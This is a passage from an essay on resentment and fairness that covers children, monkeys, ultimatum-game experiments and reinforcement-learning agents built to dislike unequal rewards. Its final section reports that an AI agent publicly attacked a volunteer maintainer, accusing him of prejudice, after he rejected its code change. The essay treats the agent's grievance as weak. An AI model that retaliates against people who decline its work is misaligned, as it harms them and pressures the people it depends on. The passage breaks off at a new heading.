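A child who rejects a smaller share may not be resentful either. *The ontogeny of children's social emotions in response to (un)fairness* notes that people also reject the worse share when nobody else is affected, which suggests that the reaction is partly frustration at getting less than they could. They reject it more often when someone else gets more, so comparison also plays a part, but comparison can produce envy as easily as resentment. In the usual task, rejecting the offer also takes away the other child's sweets, though that child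 has done nothing wrong. The rejection looks the same whether the child who makes it is angry at the experimenter for dividing the sweets unfairly, which is resentment, or only hates to see someone else with more, which is envy.

### The cucumber and the grape

In 2003 Brosnan and de Waal published an experiment that seemed to refute Aristotle's view that animals have no sense of fairness because they have no speech. As Ritov and colleagues describe it, an experimenter gave a capuchin monkey a piece of cucumber in exchange for a token, then gave her partner a grape, which capuchins greatly prefer. Some of the monkeys left the cucumber uneaten, threw it at the experimenter or stopped trading. The monkeys were less willing to trade than when both got cucumber. Their meta-analysis lists only five monkeys for this study, all female. The film of the experiment became one of the most famous in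 the study of animal behaviour. Researchers later reported inequity aversion in crows, parrots, rats, dogs and chimpanzees, among others, but several other experiments found none.

The monkey looks aggrieved, but she may not care what her partner gets. She saw a grape, wanted it, and got cucumber, which is less appealing with a grape in view. Marta's anger could be ambiguous in the same way. When the directors announce the promotion, she might be angry that it went to Colin, or just disappointed that she didn't get it. If she is just disappointed, she would have felt the same had they promoted nobody.

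To test whether a monkey refuses food because her partner got a grape or only because she saw one, researchers can show her a grape that no partner gets. Some put the grape in an empty cage, while others hold it up and then give both animals the poorer food. If she refuses as often as when her partner gets the grape, she cannot be refusing because of what her partner got. Brosnan and de Waal included an empty cage and still found that the partner made a difference, but some later studies with similar controls did not. Even when the partner does make a difference, the reason may be that a grape is harder to ignore when another monkey is eating it.

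Ritov and colleagues tried to settle the matter by pooling the original data. They requested data from 30 studies in which animals could accept or refuse a reward, and obtained 23 of the datasets, covering 60,430 observations of 302 animals from 18 species. In their main test, which they had announced in advance, the odds of a refusal were about 1.3 times as high when a partner got a better deal, but this difference was not statistically significant. In an unplanned analysis, the odds were about 1.7 times as high when a better reward was visible, whether or not a partner got it, and this difference was significant. In the 17 studies that allowed the comparison, when a better reward was visible, whether a partner received it made almost no difference to the odds of a refusal.

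On average, the animals seem to mind missing a grape but not to mind that another animal has it. The result for capuchins is much less clear. Only three studies, with 30 monkeys, could separate inequity from disappointment, and their data are compatible with anything from slightly fewer refusals when the partner gets the grape to more than twice the odds of refusal. Disappointment had no significant effect in capuchins or chimpanzees when each species was analysed separately. So nobody has yet established why capuchins throw the cucumber. Ritov and colleagues accept that inequity aversion might appear in other tasks or in more natural conditions. They are right to give little weight to the seven missing studies, since only one of those had reported inequity aversion.

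The meta-analysis left out dogs because experimenters usually count how many times a dog gives its paw before it stops, a measure that is hard to combine with simple refusals. McGetrick and Range (2018), in *Inequity aversion in dogs*, reviewed experiments on more than 140 dogs. They found that dogs do not object to a worse reward than their partner's, but do object when the partner gets a reward and they get nothing. Even this finding may not hold, because a later test with 20 dogs, described in *Perceived reward attainability may underlie dogs' responses in inequity paradigms*, failed to reproduce it. By contrast, *Bonobos respond aversively to unequal reward distributions* (2025) reports inequity aversion in bonobos, although an earlier test of five bonobos had found none.

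### A person or a machine

Engelmann, who also co-wrote the meta-analysis, had earlier proposed with other colleagues that the animals are disappointed in the experimenter. On this view, the chimpanzee is upset that a human who could have given her something better chose not to, and it does not matter what anyone else receives. The researchers tested nine chimpanzees, with either a person or a machine handing out the food and a partner either present or absent. The chimpanzees refused more often when a person gave them the food, and the partner's presence did not make refusals more likely.

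*Social disappointment and partner presence affect long-tailed macaque refusal behaviour* reports a similar experiment with twelve monkeys. They pulled a lever for poor food, and in half the trials a partner working beside them got better food. These monkeys, too, refused more often when a human rewarded them than when a machine did. The partner also had some effect, which could come from competition for food or from animals stimulating one another's behaviour.

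On this explanation, the monkey's refusal does not show a sense of fairness, but it may show something closer to resentment. Inequity aversion is a response to how much each individual has. A monkey who refuses food from a person but accepts the same food from a machine is responding to who is treating her badly. Rousseau thought the baby responded in the same way, and he distinguished between resistance that comes from wills and resistance that comes from things.

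The refusals could also come from frustrated expectation. Captive animals get most of their treats from people, so they may have learned to expect good food from a human hand and nothing in particular from a machine. In that case, the monkey would be disappointed but have no grievance against the person. A better test would compare a person who will not hand over the grape with one who is trying to but cannot, because the animal would expect the same from both. So far, the experiments with machines show disappointment that depends on who provides the food, but not resentment.

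Ritov and colleagues suggest that animals may lack the abilities that a protest against inequity requires. The animal would have to keep track of how the experimenter treats her and her partner, compare the two treatments by a standard such as equality, realise that he could have treated them alike, and infer that he had wronged her. This is a good description of what it takes to resent unfair treatment, and Rawls could accept most of it. But inequity aversion requires less, since an animal could hate to see her partner with more without inferring anything about the experimenter. By Ritov and colleagues' criteria, it is not obvious that a four-year-old who turns down her sweets is protesting against inequity.

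### Own losses and other people's

Anger at pain and frustration is the most likely of these responses to be innate. Babies show it before anyone could have taught it to them, and animals of many species refuse a reward they would otherwise accept when they can see a better one. The evidence is weaker for the tendency to turn against an aggressor. It appears by eight months, apparently without teaching, but the experiments were small, and researchers have failed to reproduce the preference for helpers, which is a reason to be cautious about any result based on a few dozen babies. The dislike of having less is innate in the sense that it occurs in every society where researchers have looked for it. But it appears too late to show that children develop it untaught, and the evidence that other animals share it is poor.

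None of these experiments shows that an untaught child or an animal thinks someone has wronged her. Rawls, who placed resentment in the strict sense at the last stage of moral development, could call every reaction in them anger or annoyance. Reid could reply that he never expected infants to have the notion of an injury, since he thought it grows with reason. So the experiments do little to decide between Reid and Hume, though they make it harder to believe that children start with only anger at their own pain.

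The sharing tasks suggest that children protest at their own loss before they show concern for others. They object to having less at about four, and often do not object to having more until several years later. Mill would have expected this order, because he thought that sympathy extends an animal desire to retaliate. But at eight months babies turn against an aggressor who has done nothing to them, and before they are two they expect a pair of puppets to get equal shares. If those results hold up, children respond in some way to how others are treated long before they object to getting less themselves.

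Much of the discrepancy probably arises because the tasks differ in how much the child must give up. A baby gives up nothing by looking at an aggressor. A child who objects to having more must throw away sweets she could keep, so greed conflicts with fairness, whereas a child who objects to having less is motivated by both. A five-year-old who keeps the larger share may know that it is unfair. The late age therefore shows when concern for others becomes strong enough to overcome self-interest, and that concern may have existed for years before.

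Rousseau was probably right that a baby is furious about his own pain before he notices anyone else's. It is much less certain that children object to unfairness to themselves before they object to unfairness to others. A test would have to make both kinds of protest equally easy, for instance by letting two-year-olds object, without losing anything, both when they get the smaller share and when another child does.

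## A refused offer: what adults punish in bargaining experiments

An adult who refuses an unequal offer may be resentful or merely envious, like a child who turns down the smaller share of sweets. Experimenters can more easily find out which with adults, because they can change what the adults know about the person who made the offer.

### The ultimatum game

In the ultimatum game, two strangers have ten dollars to divide. One, the proposer, suggests a split. If the other, the responder, accepts, each gets the proposed share; if she refuses, neither gets anything. Güth, Schmittberger and Schwarze published the first experiment with the game in 1982. Güth later recalled that studying economics had strengthened his interest in fairness, which he wanted to analyse with game theory.

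In *The Economics of Fairness, Reciprocity and Altruism*, Fehr and Schmidt (2006) draw on hundreds of experiments and report that the vast majority of proposers offer between 40 and 50 per cent. Responders refuse offers of less than 20 per cent about half the time, and usually explain that the offer was unfair. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept a single cent, and the proposer, knowing this, would offer no more. Larger sums make little difference. In one Indonesian experiment the money was worth three months' income to the participants, and most proposers still offered at least 40 per cent.

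Proposers make offers partly out of generosity and partly out of fear. In the dictator game, where the recipient must accept whatever she is given, people give away between 10 and 25 per cent on average, and the most common gifts are half and nothing. The recipient's position is roughly that of Hume's weak creatures. The responder in the impunity game is even closer to that position, because she can refuse her own share but the proposer keeps his whatever she does. Most proposers in that game were quite willing to make very unfair offers. Fear of resentment evidently restrains people, as Butler thought.

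The dictator game supports only cautious conclusions, however. Fehr and Schmidt compare using it to test theories of fairness with testing the laws of gravity with a table tennis ball, because small changes in the set-up have large effects. In one version the dictators first earned their money in a quiz, and roughly 90 per cent gave nothing. Perhaps they thought, as Reid would have, that working for the money made it theirs.

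### Putting a price on inequality

Why would anyone refuse two dollars? Fehr and Schmidt, in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition, and Cooperation* (1999), suggested that some people dislike unequal outcomes enough to pay to avoid them. This is the inequity aversion that psychologists have looked for in children and monkeys. For two players, the value of an outcome to one of them is

U = x − α × max(y − x, 0) − β × max(x − y, 0)

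where x is her own payoff and y is the other player's. The second term is her shortfall, if she has one, multiplied by α, which measures how much each dollar of it bothers her. The third term does the same for any excess, with β in place of α. Fehr and Schmidt assume that β is never larger than α, so that having less is at least as bad as having more. They also assume that β is at least zero and below 1. Someone with a β of 1 would throw a dollar away merely to be less far ahead, which they find very implausible, although the Finnish six-year-olds who threw away a spare item did more or less that.

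Suppose the proposer offers $2 out of $10 and keeps $8. The responder gets $6 less than the proposer, so accepting is worth 2 − 6α to her, where α is the value she places on closing each dollar of the gap. Refusing is worth 0 because it leaves both players with nothing. She therefore refuses if α is above one third, which means that closing each dollar of the gap is worth more than about 33 cents to her.

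More generally, the smallest share she will accept is α / (1 + 2α) of the total. With an α of three quarters, she refuses anything under 30 per cent. The smallest acceptable share is below a half however large α is, so nobody in the model refuses an equal split. Nobody refuses more than half either, because β is too small to make refusing worthwhile.

In Papua New Guinea, though, responders often did refuse offers of more than half. CORE Econ's *Unit 4 Strategic interactions and social dilemmas* offers two explanations. They may have disliked the inequality even though it favoured them, or they may have wanted to avoid the social debt that comes with a large gift. The first explanation would require a much larger β than the model allows. The second does not depend on a dislike of inequality. Reid defined a favour as more than is due, and a person who expects to owe gratitude for one may sensibly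 prefer not to receive it.

Refusal rates vary less elsewhere. When one team ran the game in four countries, responders in Slovenia and the United States refused significantly more often than those in Japan and Israel. So even if the readiness to refuse an unfair offer were universal, people would still have to learn from those around them what makes an offer unfair, or how much unfairness to tolerate.

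The formula does not explain where the standard of fairness comes from. Fehr and Schmidt say that people judge an outcome against a reference point, which itself results from complicated social comparisons. They choose equality as the reference point because participants arrive at the laboratory as equals, know nothing about one another and get their roles by chance. That choice is reasonable, but it means they assume what each player ought to get and use the model to calculate what people will pay to enforce it.

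Responders also probably do not calculate the formula in their heads. *Simple Heuristics in a Social Game* compares the response times expected if people use the formula with those expected if they work through a short series of questions. The observed times suggest that a substantial proportion of responders consider several social factors one after another. Whether the proposer could have made a better offer might well be one of these factors, and the formula does not include it.

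### What else he could have offered

The formula depends only on how much each person ends up with. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher (2003) showed in *On the Nature of Fair Behavior* that responders also care about what else the proposer could have offered. The proposer chose between two ways of splitting ten dollars, and the responder knew both. When the proposer kept eight dollars and offered two, 45 per cent of responders refused if he could have split the money equally. Only 9 per cent refused the same offer if his only alternative was to keep all ten dollars.

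Accepting is worth 2 − 6α in both cases, so the same people should have refused each time. But the responder can infer different things about the man who made the offer. If he passed over an equal split, he was probably putting himself first. If his alternative was to leave the responder with nothing, he chose the more generous of his two options, and punishing him for it would be rather ungracious.

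In Strawson's terms, a proposer who could not have offered more has an excuse much like "They left him no alternative". An experiment by Kagel, Kim and Moser, which Fehr and Schmidt describe, tests another excuse, "He hadn't realized". The players divided 100 chips, and in one version each chip was worth three times as much to the proposer as to the responder, so an equal division of the money gave the responder 75 chips. Responders refused unequal divisions much more often when they knew that the proposer was aware of the chips' values than when they knew that he was not, although the same division gave them the same amount of money in both cases.

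When Falk and his colleagues gave some proposers no choice but to make the 8–2 offer, a significant number of responders still refused it. Some of them may simply have hated having less. Others may have been angry first and thought about the proposer's situation afterwards, like the man in Smith's example who is knocked down by a runaway horse.

### Computers and lotteries

Another way to remove bad intentions is to let a machine make the offer. Blount (1995), in *When Social Outcomes Aren't Fair*, compared offers made by the other player, by a computer picking at random, and by a third person. Responders would settle for substantially less when the computer had picked the offer, as one would expect if they resent greed. But they would not settle for significantly less when the third person had chosen it, even though he had no stake in the result.

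This second result is puzzling if refusals punish greed. Perhaps responders were angry with the third person for choosing an unfair split on purpose. If so, they punished the wrong person, because a refusal cost the other player his money and the third person nothing. But the experiment's flaws make it risky to rely much on this result. In two of its three versions, participants had to decide both as proposer and as responder before they learned which role they would have. In one version, they believed that the proposals came from real people when the experimenters had made them all, and they received a flat fee whatever they decided.

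Later experiments avoided these problems and made sure responders knew that a refusal would cost a real person money. In one by Offerman, people were 67 per cent more likely to reduce the other player's payoff after a low offer he had chosen than after one a computer had chosen for him. In another, the first player could give the second money or take some away, and the second could then pay to reduce the first's income by three times what he spent. Whatever the amount taken, victims spent more on revenge if the first player had decided to take it than if a random device had, though they spent something even in the random case.

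The same holds without any deception. In *When Fairness Matters*, Harvey, Nickerson and Wozniak (2023) let some proposers choose their offers and assigned others theirs by lottery. In every condition, responders were more likely to refuse unequal offers than equal ones, so inequality seems to put people off even when it results from chance and no one is to blame.

In the best-known experiment with a computer, reported in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, Sanfey and colleagues (2003) scanned the brains of 19 people as they responded to offers to split ten dollars. Each participant met ten partners beforehand, then received ten offers supposedly from them and ten from a computer. The researchers had fixed the human partners' offers in advance, and the two sets were identical. The participants accepted every equal split, but they refused offers of one or two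 dollars significantly more often when they thought a person had made them.

This is weaker evidence about intentions than Offerman's experiment. A computer presumably has no use for eight dollars, so refusing its offer does not stop anyone from having more than the responder. Neither someone who cared only about inequality between people nor someone who wanted to punish greed would have a reason to refuse.

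The scans showed more activity in the anterior insula, a brain region associated with unpleasant feelings, when the unfair offer came from a person than when it came from the computer. Participants with more activity there also refused more of the unfair offers. Sanfey and colleagues take this as evidence that emotion influences the decision, which fits people's reports of anger in such experiments. But the same region also responds to pain, hunger, thirst and disgust, so we can't tell from a scan whether a responder felt wronged or merely disgusted by an offer of one dollar.

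### Closing the gap or hitting back

In the ordinary game, a refusal both makes the players equal and costs the proposer his eight dollars. Falk, Fehr and Fischbacher separated these effects in a 2000 experiment described in Fehr and Schmidt's review. Proposers chose between a 5–5 and an 8–2 split. In the standard version, where a refusal left both players with nothing, 56 per cent of responders refused the 8–2 split. In the other version, a refusal took only two dollars from each player, leaving the responder with nothing and the proposer with six.

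Refusing is then pointless for anyone who only dislikes inequality, because the gap remains six dollars and she loses two dollars. Yet 19 per cent refused. Fehr and Schmidt conclude that roughly a third of the refusals in the standard game are consistent with a pure taste for punishment.

The figure of a third may be too low. In the standard game, a responder who refuses gives up two dollars and the proposer loses eight. In the altered game, she gives up the same two dollars but he loses only two. Some of the people who stopped refusing may therefore have still wanted revenge, but decided that taking two dollars from the proposer was not worth losing two of their own. On the other hand, some people pay to hurt others out of spite rather than resentment. They dislike seeing others do well, however those others came by their money. But spite does not explain why the proposer's alternatives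 matter so much.

Smith thought that a resentful person chiefly wants the offender to know why he is suffering. In *The Covered Response Ultimatum Game*, Abbink, Sadrieh and Zamir (1999) tested a similar idea by not telling proposers how responders had reacted to unequal offers. Responders still often refused, but less often than when the proposer would find out. So some responders seem to want to teach the proposer a lesson, as Smith would expect, while others will give up money to resist an unfair offer even if the proposer learns nothing from it.

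Overall, the evidence suggests that adults have both a dislike of getting less than others and something that behaves like resentment. Fehr and Schmidt reach much the same view in their review, and they had already accepted in their 1999 paper that intentions matter. They left intentions out of the formula because including them would have made the mathematics much harder, and they wanted a model that also worked for markets and large groups. That is a fair reason for an economist, but it means that a good fit between the formula and people's choices is not evidence that people feel no resentment.

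A rival explanation appeals to the proposer's character rather than his intention. The economist David Levine suggested that people are kind to those they think are kind and hostile to those they think are spiteful. Proposing 8–2 when 5–5 was possible is a sign of a selfish person, so Levine's theory also predicts more refusals in that case. Hume, who thought intentions matter partly for what they reveal about character, would have found the two explanations hard to separate. They would predict different responses if a man known to be selfish made a low offer by mistake. A responder who resents the offer should let him off, but one who dislikes selfish people has no less reason to punish him.

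### Paying on someone else's behalf

All these responders have lost money themselves, so their refusals bear on resentment. Studying indignation requires an observer who has lost nothing. In a third-party punishment game, which Fehr and Fischbacher studied in 2004, one player divides money with another, and such an observer can pay to reduce the divider's income. A selfish observer would keep her money, and Fehr and Schmidt list the game among those that helped persuade economists that self-interest does not explain everything.

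The formula is self-centred in that a person compares her own payoff with everyone else's but does not mind inequality among the others. Suppose Joan has five dollars and watches Colin keep all ten for himself and leave Marta with nothing. Joan might pay to reduce Colin's payoff, but according to the formula only because he has more than she does. Now suppose Joan has ten dollars, and Colin keeps eight and gives Marta two. If Joan pays a dollar to take three from Colin, she is poorer and, on balance, further ahead of the other two than before, so according to the formula she will never do it. If she does it anyway, she must mind something about how Colin treated Marta, rather than how his payoff compares with her own.

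It is harder to say what Joan minds. The psychologist C. Daniel Batson and his colleagues have asked whether such anger is about unfairness or about harm to someone the angry person cares for. If Joan is fond of Marta, she may be angry simply because Marta is worse off. Smith and Reid would not be surprised if observers were angrier on behalf of their friends.

Separating the two requires varying one while holding the other fixed. Joan could watch Colin cheat her friend Marta, and then watch him cheat a stranger out of the same sum. If only the first makes her angry, her indignation depends on caring about the victim. She could also watch Marta lose money because of Colin's choice, and then lose the same amount in a lottery. If only the loss Colin caused makes her angry, harm to a friend is not enough to anger her, and it matters to her that somebody did it.

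But the first comparison is easy to overinterpret. If Joan is angry only on her friends' behalf, then affection is part of the explanation of her anger, but it doesn't follow that her anger is about the harm rather than the unfairness. A man may notice only the misprints in his own books and still be annoyed at them because they are misprints. Similarly, fondness could make Joan notice an injustice she would otherwise have overlooked. It would count against her sense of justice if she were just as angry when Marta lost the money fairly.

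Fair-minded observers may also disagree about what is unfair, and so could feel quite differently about the same division. In one three-player game, the person dividing the money always received four dollars, less than either of the others, and decided only how much they got. She could give them 14 and 5, or 8 and 7, which was more equal but reduced the total by four dollars. Fehr and Schmidt report that 51 per cent of the participants who did not study economics or business chose the more equal split, against 26 per cent of those who did. Economists learn early on that a larger total is a good thing, though people who already think so may also be more likely to study economics.

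### Do those who refuse think they have been wronged?

Unlike monkeys that refuse cucumber, human responders can explain their refusals, and they say that low offers are unfair. This seems to be the sort of explanation that Rawls required for resentment. Hume would suspect that the anger came first, and asking a responder why she refused two dollars encourages her to find an injury that justifies her anger.

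Her choices can't settle this either. They show that she responds to the proposer's intentions, but she could do so because she thinks he wronged her or because she thinks he despises her. Either thought would make her refuse an 8–2 offer when he could have split the money equally, and would fade if he had no better option. The same difference separated Reid from Hume, and it is hard to see how any pattern of refusals could show which explanation is right.

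An accepted offer is no easier to interpret. Güth, Marchand and Rullière had several responders compete for one proposer's money. If any of them accepted, the proposer kept his share, and one of those who had accepted got the rest. By the fifth and last round, 71 per cent of responders were willing to accept nothing. They may still have minded unfair offers, but refusing would probably not have stopped the proposer from getting his money, because somebody else was likely to accept. People with bad jobs and no savings are often in this position, and their silence does not mean that they have no complaint.

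Experimenters could do more with these games to identify people like Crane, the egoist antique dealer. Crane might refuse two dollars as angrily as anyone when he is the responder, and offer half when he is the proposer because he fears a refusal. He would keep everything in the dictator game, where he has nothing to fear. An experimenter could have the same people play as responders in the ultimatum game and as dictators with other strangers, and see how many punish low offers but give nothing themselves. Some of these would be hypocrites who believe in fairness and fail to live up to it. But if someone isn't embarrassed by the comparison and doesn't think the strangers he gave nothing to have a complaint, Rawls would be right to doubt that his anger was ever about fairness.

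## Learning agents built to dislike unequal rewards

Experimenters have to infer from a person's choices why she refuses two dollars, but the designer of an artificial agent specifies its motive. In *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018) put the formula that Fehr and Schmidt had proposed for people into programs that learn to play simple video games. Anyone can check from the formula exactly what such an agent responds to. Later researchers have built on this work.

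In reinforcement learning, a program tries out actions and receives a number, called a reward, after each one. It gradually comes to favor the actions that have tended to bring more reward. These agents "dislike" inequality only in the sense that their designers reduce their reward when rewards are unequal.

### A dirty river and a shared orchard

Hughes and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind used two games. In each, five agents move around a grid and gain one point for every apple they collect.

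In Cleanup, waste builds up in a river, and the dirtier the river is, the more slowly apples grow. At the start there is so much waste that none grow. An agent earns nothing for cleaning the river and has to leave the orchard to do it. Each agent does best by picking apples while others clean, but if they all try this, no apples grow.

In Harvest, apples grow back only near other apples. At each step, an empty spot has a 5 per cent chance of growing an apple if at least three others are close by, half a per cent if one is, and no chance if none are. Agents that strip a patch therefore destroy it permanently. The agents would all do better by holding back, but each gains in the short run by taking what is left.

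In both games, an agent can also give up one point to fine another agent fifty points. The rules do not specify what fines are for.

### A penalty on running averages

Fehr and Schmidt's formula compares what people have at the end of a game. In these games, points arrive one at a time. If two agents took turns picking apples, one of them would be ahead at every step, and a step-by-step comparison would keep penalising both even though they were doing equally well. Hughes and colleagues therefore compared running averages of past reward. Strictly speaking, these are fading totals: at each step the program shrinks an agent's old total by a fixed proportion and adds its new reward. The agent then learns from this modified reward:

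u = r − α/(N − 1) × Σ max(eⱼ − e, 0) − β/(N − 1) × Σ max(e − eⱼ, 0)

Here r is the agent's ordinary reward at that step, e is its fading total, eⱼ is another agent's fading total, and N is the number of agents. The sums run over all other agents. As before, α is the weight on having less than others and β is the weight on having more.

Here is one step for three agents, with invented numbers. Old totals shrink by a tenth, α is 0.5 and β is 0.1. A has just picked an apple, B has picked many in the past, and C has been cleaning the river.

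| Agent | Old total | Reward now | New total | Penalty for having less | Penalty for having more | Modified reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 10 | 2 | 0.5 | −1.5 |
| B | 20 | 0 | 18 | 0 | 1.3 | −1.3 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 0 | 7 | 0 | −7 |

For example, A is 8 behind B, which reduces A's reward by 0.5/2 × 8 = 2, and 10 ahead of C, which reduces it by another 0.1/2 × 10 = 0.5.

C has done the useful work and gets by far the worst result. If it had used this step to fine B, its modified reward would have been −5.3 instead of −7, because B would no longer have been ahead of it. Fining A would have lowered the reward to −7.7, since B would still have been far ahead. Nobody has programmed C to punish anyone, but it can learn by trial and error that fining the agent with the most points raises its own modified reward.

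### Which penalty helped in which game

The penalty for having more worked best in Cleanup. An agent that is ahead can shrink the gap by cleaning, because this grows apples for the others. In groups of five agents with this penalty, two regularly cleaned large amounts of waste. The penalty for having less did not help there, because fining an idle agent does not make cleaning more attractive.

In Harvest, by contrast, the penalty for having less helped much more, even when only one agent had it. The penalty for having more helped a little when all five agents had it. An agent that strips a patch immediately pulls ahead, so an agent with the penalty for having less learns to fine it, and the fined agent learns to hold back. The benefit disappeared when Hughes and colleagues delayed the penalties. They conclude that the penalty works as an early warning, since the damage from over-harvesting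 shows up much later.

*Social Influence as Intrinsic Motivation for Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Jaques, Lazaridou and colleagues, 2018) lists a group score of 275 for inequity-averse agents in Cleanup, against 89 for ordinary learners, and 750 against 485 in Harvest. The Harvest figures leave out any run in which one agent never learned to pick apples, because having one fewer competitor makes it easier for the rest to harvest sustainably. Each fine used to keep order in Harvest destroyed as many points as 51 apples were worth, and Hughes and colleagues call the method grossly inefficient.

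The benefit also does not always appear. In *Kindness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Alamiyan-Harandi, Hassanjani and Ramazi (2023) tested agents with only the penalty for having more than others. These agents scored below ordinary learners in both games, with 402 against 471 in Cleanup and 495 against 622 in Harvest. The Harvest result is not very surprising, since that penalty had never helped much there. The Cleanup result does conflict with the earlier work, though the agents used a different learning algorithm.

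### Good fortune as an offence

A smaller experiment by Hughes and colleagues shows the effect of the penalty for having less. Two agents sit in separate rooms, and one starts with twice as many apples as the other. The poorer agent can press a button that removes the richer one's remaining apples, but it gains nothing from this. Ordinary learners never pressed the button, but agents with the penalty did, even though the richer agent had not taken anything from anyone. Hughes and colleagues describe this penalty as a simplified model of envy, and the penalty for having more as one of guilt.

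In Harvest, the agent that is ahead has usually taken too much, so it is easy to mistake this envy for something better. *Fairness over Equality* (Demir, Aydın and colleagues, 2026) separated being ahead from taking too much. It put ten agents in a version of Harvest where an apple was worth half a point to five of them and one and a half points to the others. The low earners fell behind however they behaved. With the inequity penalties, they stopped moving and left the apples to the high earners. Under a related method, which also rewards equality, the low earners used a beam that temporarily removes its target from the game, mainly against the high earners.

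Demir and colleagues explain the mistake with two prisoners, one of whom will serve five extra years whatever happens because of an earlier conviction. If he betrays a partner who stays silent, he gets five years and the partner gets three. Anyone comparing only the sentences would think the traitor had done worse. They instead measure each agent's total on a scale from its own lowest to its own highest. The traitor then scores 1, the best he could have done, and his partner scores 0. With this change and two others, both groups in Harvest cooperated more.

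The remedy assumes that the difference in what apples are worth is not itself unfair. If the firm paid Marta a third of Colin's salary for the same work, rescaling their incomes would hide the unequal pay she had reason to resent.

### Caring about the total

Designers could avoid envy by having every agent work for the group's total reward, which is closer to benevolence, but this can leave one agent working mainly for another's benefit. Jaques and colleagues tried this and got higher totals, but in Cleanup they found no reasonably successful solution in which every agent earned something. *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment* (2025) reports a similar result, with one agent monopolising the apples while another mostly cleaned.

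Wei, Ogura and colleagues (2022), in *Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation*, combined concern for the other's reward with concern for equality in pairs of agents. Their results suggest that weight on the other's reward leads agents to contribute, and that adding weight on equality leads both agents in a pair to contribute. Pity and a sense of justice may differ in a similar way in people, though the agents' weights involve no pain at another's suffering.

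### Reading intentions and accepting excuses

People who turned down an 8–2 split in the bargaining experiments cared whether the proposer could have offered more. The 2018 agents cannot take this into account, because their penalty depends only on points. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (2024) describes an agent that comes a step closer to resentment. It keeps a balance of how much each of the others has raised or lowered its expected reward, and learns to repay them in kind. It responds to what others do to it rather than to what they have, but it does not distinguish forced acts from malicious ones.

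To take account of intention, an agent would have to estimate what another agent was trying to do and make its penalty depend on that estimate. Alamiyan-Harandi and colleagues say they have done this. Their program predicts how the surroundings would have changed if the other agent had acted differently, and compares the effect of what that agent did with the largest effect it could have had. It then multiplies the inequity penalty by the resulting score. These agents did well, with 757 points in Cleanup and 679 in Harvest. But the score measures impact, not intention. An agent that wrecked a patch by accident could score as high as one that did it on purpose, and an agent that tried to do harm but failed would score very low.

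*Evolving general cooperation with a Bayesian theory of mind* (Kleiman-Weiner, Vientós and colleagues, 2025) comes much closer. Its agent, the Bayesian Reciprocator, uses others' behaviour to estimate how much they care about anyone else. It weights each agent's payoff by the probability that the agent values others in the same way as it does, then adds the result to its own payoff. Suppose Alice can give up one point so that Bob gains three. If she refuses at the outset, Bob thinks it more likely that she is selfish, but if she refuses just after he refused her, he allows that she may only be reciprocating. The program also allows for mistakes, in which someone means to give but accidentally does something else. In simulated evolution, where successful types multiply, this agent outcompeted simpler strategies in most of the conditions tested.

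So the agent can recognise something like "He didn't mean to". However, it estimates people's character, as in David Levine's theory of bargaining. Once it is sure that someone is generous to everybody without conditions, it gives that person's welfare no weight because they are not of its own type, which most people would consider unfair.

To accept an excuse, the 2018 agents would have to estimate intention, record which act produced a gap in rewards, and cancel the penalty on learning that the act was accidental or forced. C's penalty shrinks only when the reward totals change, whereas Marta stops resenting Colin when she hears about the deleted slide, even though she still has no promotion.

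Better information about others may also do little by itself to increase cooperation. In *Empathy Modeling in Active Inference Agents for Perspective-Taking and Alignment* (2026), letting agents learn their partner's disposition raised mutual cooperation from 46.9 to 52.8 per cent at most. Making agents give more weight to their partner's welfare brought cooperation close to its maximum, whether or not they learned the partner's disposition.

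### From a gap to a wrong

Tang, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Punishment for Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games*, built agents that punish others for particular acts rather than for their total rewards. Each agent first trains a network to identify "defection", meaning the acts by another agent that would most reduce its own reward. It then fines the other agent in proportion to the harm. In a game where players contribute to a common pool, the fine for giving nothing had a weight of 1, the fines for two partial contributions had weights of 0.79 and 0.70, and full contributors were not fined. In a game about clearing snow, the group earned about 120 points when agents used the trained network to decide whom to fine, and 32 when they used an untrained one.

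The graded fines look like a sense of proportion. The agents also fine less often when fines are not working, which saves them points and looks a little like exempting those who cannot respond to a demand. But they would ease off just as much on an agent that understood the fines and defied them as on one that could not learn, whereas Robert Harris's defiance made people more indignant. "Defection" also just means anything that lowers the punisher's score, so a rival who fairly picked an apple before the punisher reached it could count as a defector.

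An act can be a wrong only if there is some standard of what agents may do that doesn't depend on who gains or loses by it. In *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation* (2025), the standard is a shared limit on how much each agent may harvest, which the agents use to decide whom to punish. An agent with such a limit could distinguish a neighbour who took too much from one who was merely lucky. But it could enforce the limit merely because doing so increased its own reward. To have even the beginnings of a sense of justice, it would also have to count its own breaches against itself and object when one agent wronged another.

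The 2018 formula cannot produce such an objection, because each agent compares only itself with the others. Suppose that, in the step after the one in the table, B fines C for no reason. This doubles A's penalty, from 2.25 to 4.5, but only because A is now much further ahead of C. If A then fined B, A would go from behind B to far ahead of B, and A's modified reward would fall again.

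## Language models that express indignation

In February 2026, an AI agent using the name MJ Rathbun submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a popular free program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, rejected it, and the agent published an article about him. Willison (2026), in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, reported that the article accused Shambaugh of prejudice and that the agent linked to it in reply to the rejection. PC Gamer's *A human software engineer rejected an AI agent's code change request* quotes Shambaugh's remark that the article used the language of oppression.

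Shambaugh calls the article indignant in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, the series of posts from which Willison took his title. "Resentful" would be more exact, since the article complained about the agent's own treatment. The agents in the apple-picking games could only respond to gaps in reward. MJ Rathbun ran on language models, which learn to predict text from an enormous amount of human writing, so it could name a culprit and describe what he had done wrong. Rawls thought that a person resents only if he would explain his anger by citing a wrong. The agent cited one without being asked, but a program might produce such an explanation merely because people who have been turned away often write that way.

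The grievance was weak. Shambaugh had written up the task and set it aside so that beginners could learn how to contribute, which he says took him longer than making the change himself would have. The project also requires a human to be involved in any new code. The volunteers later decided that the speed gain varied too much between computers to be worthwhile, so they would not have used the code anyway. None of this shows contempt for the agent, and reserving a task for beginners does not insult more skilled contributors.

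### What the operator had asked for

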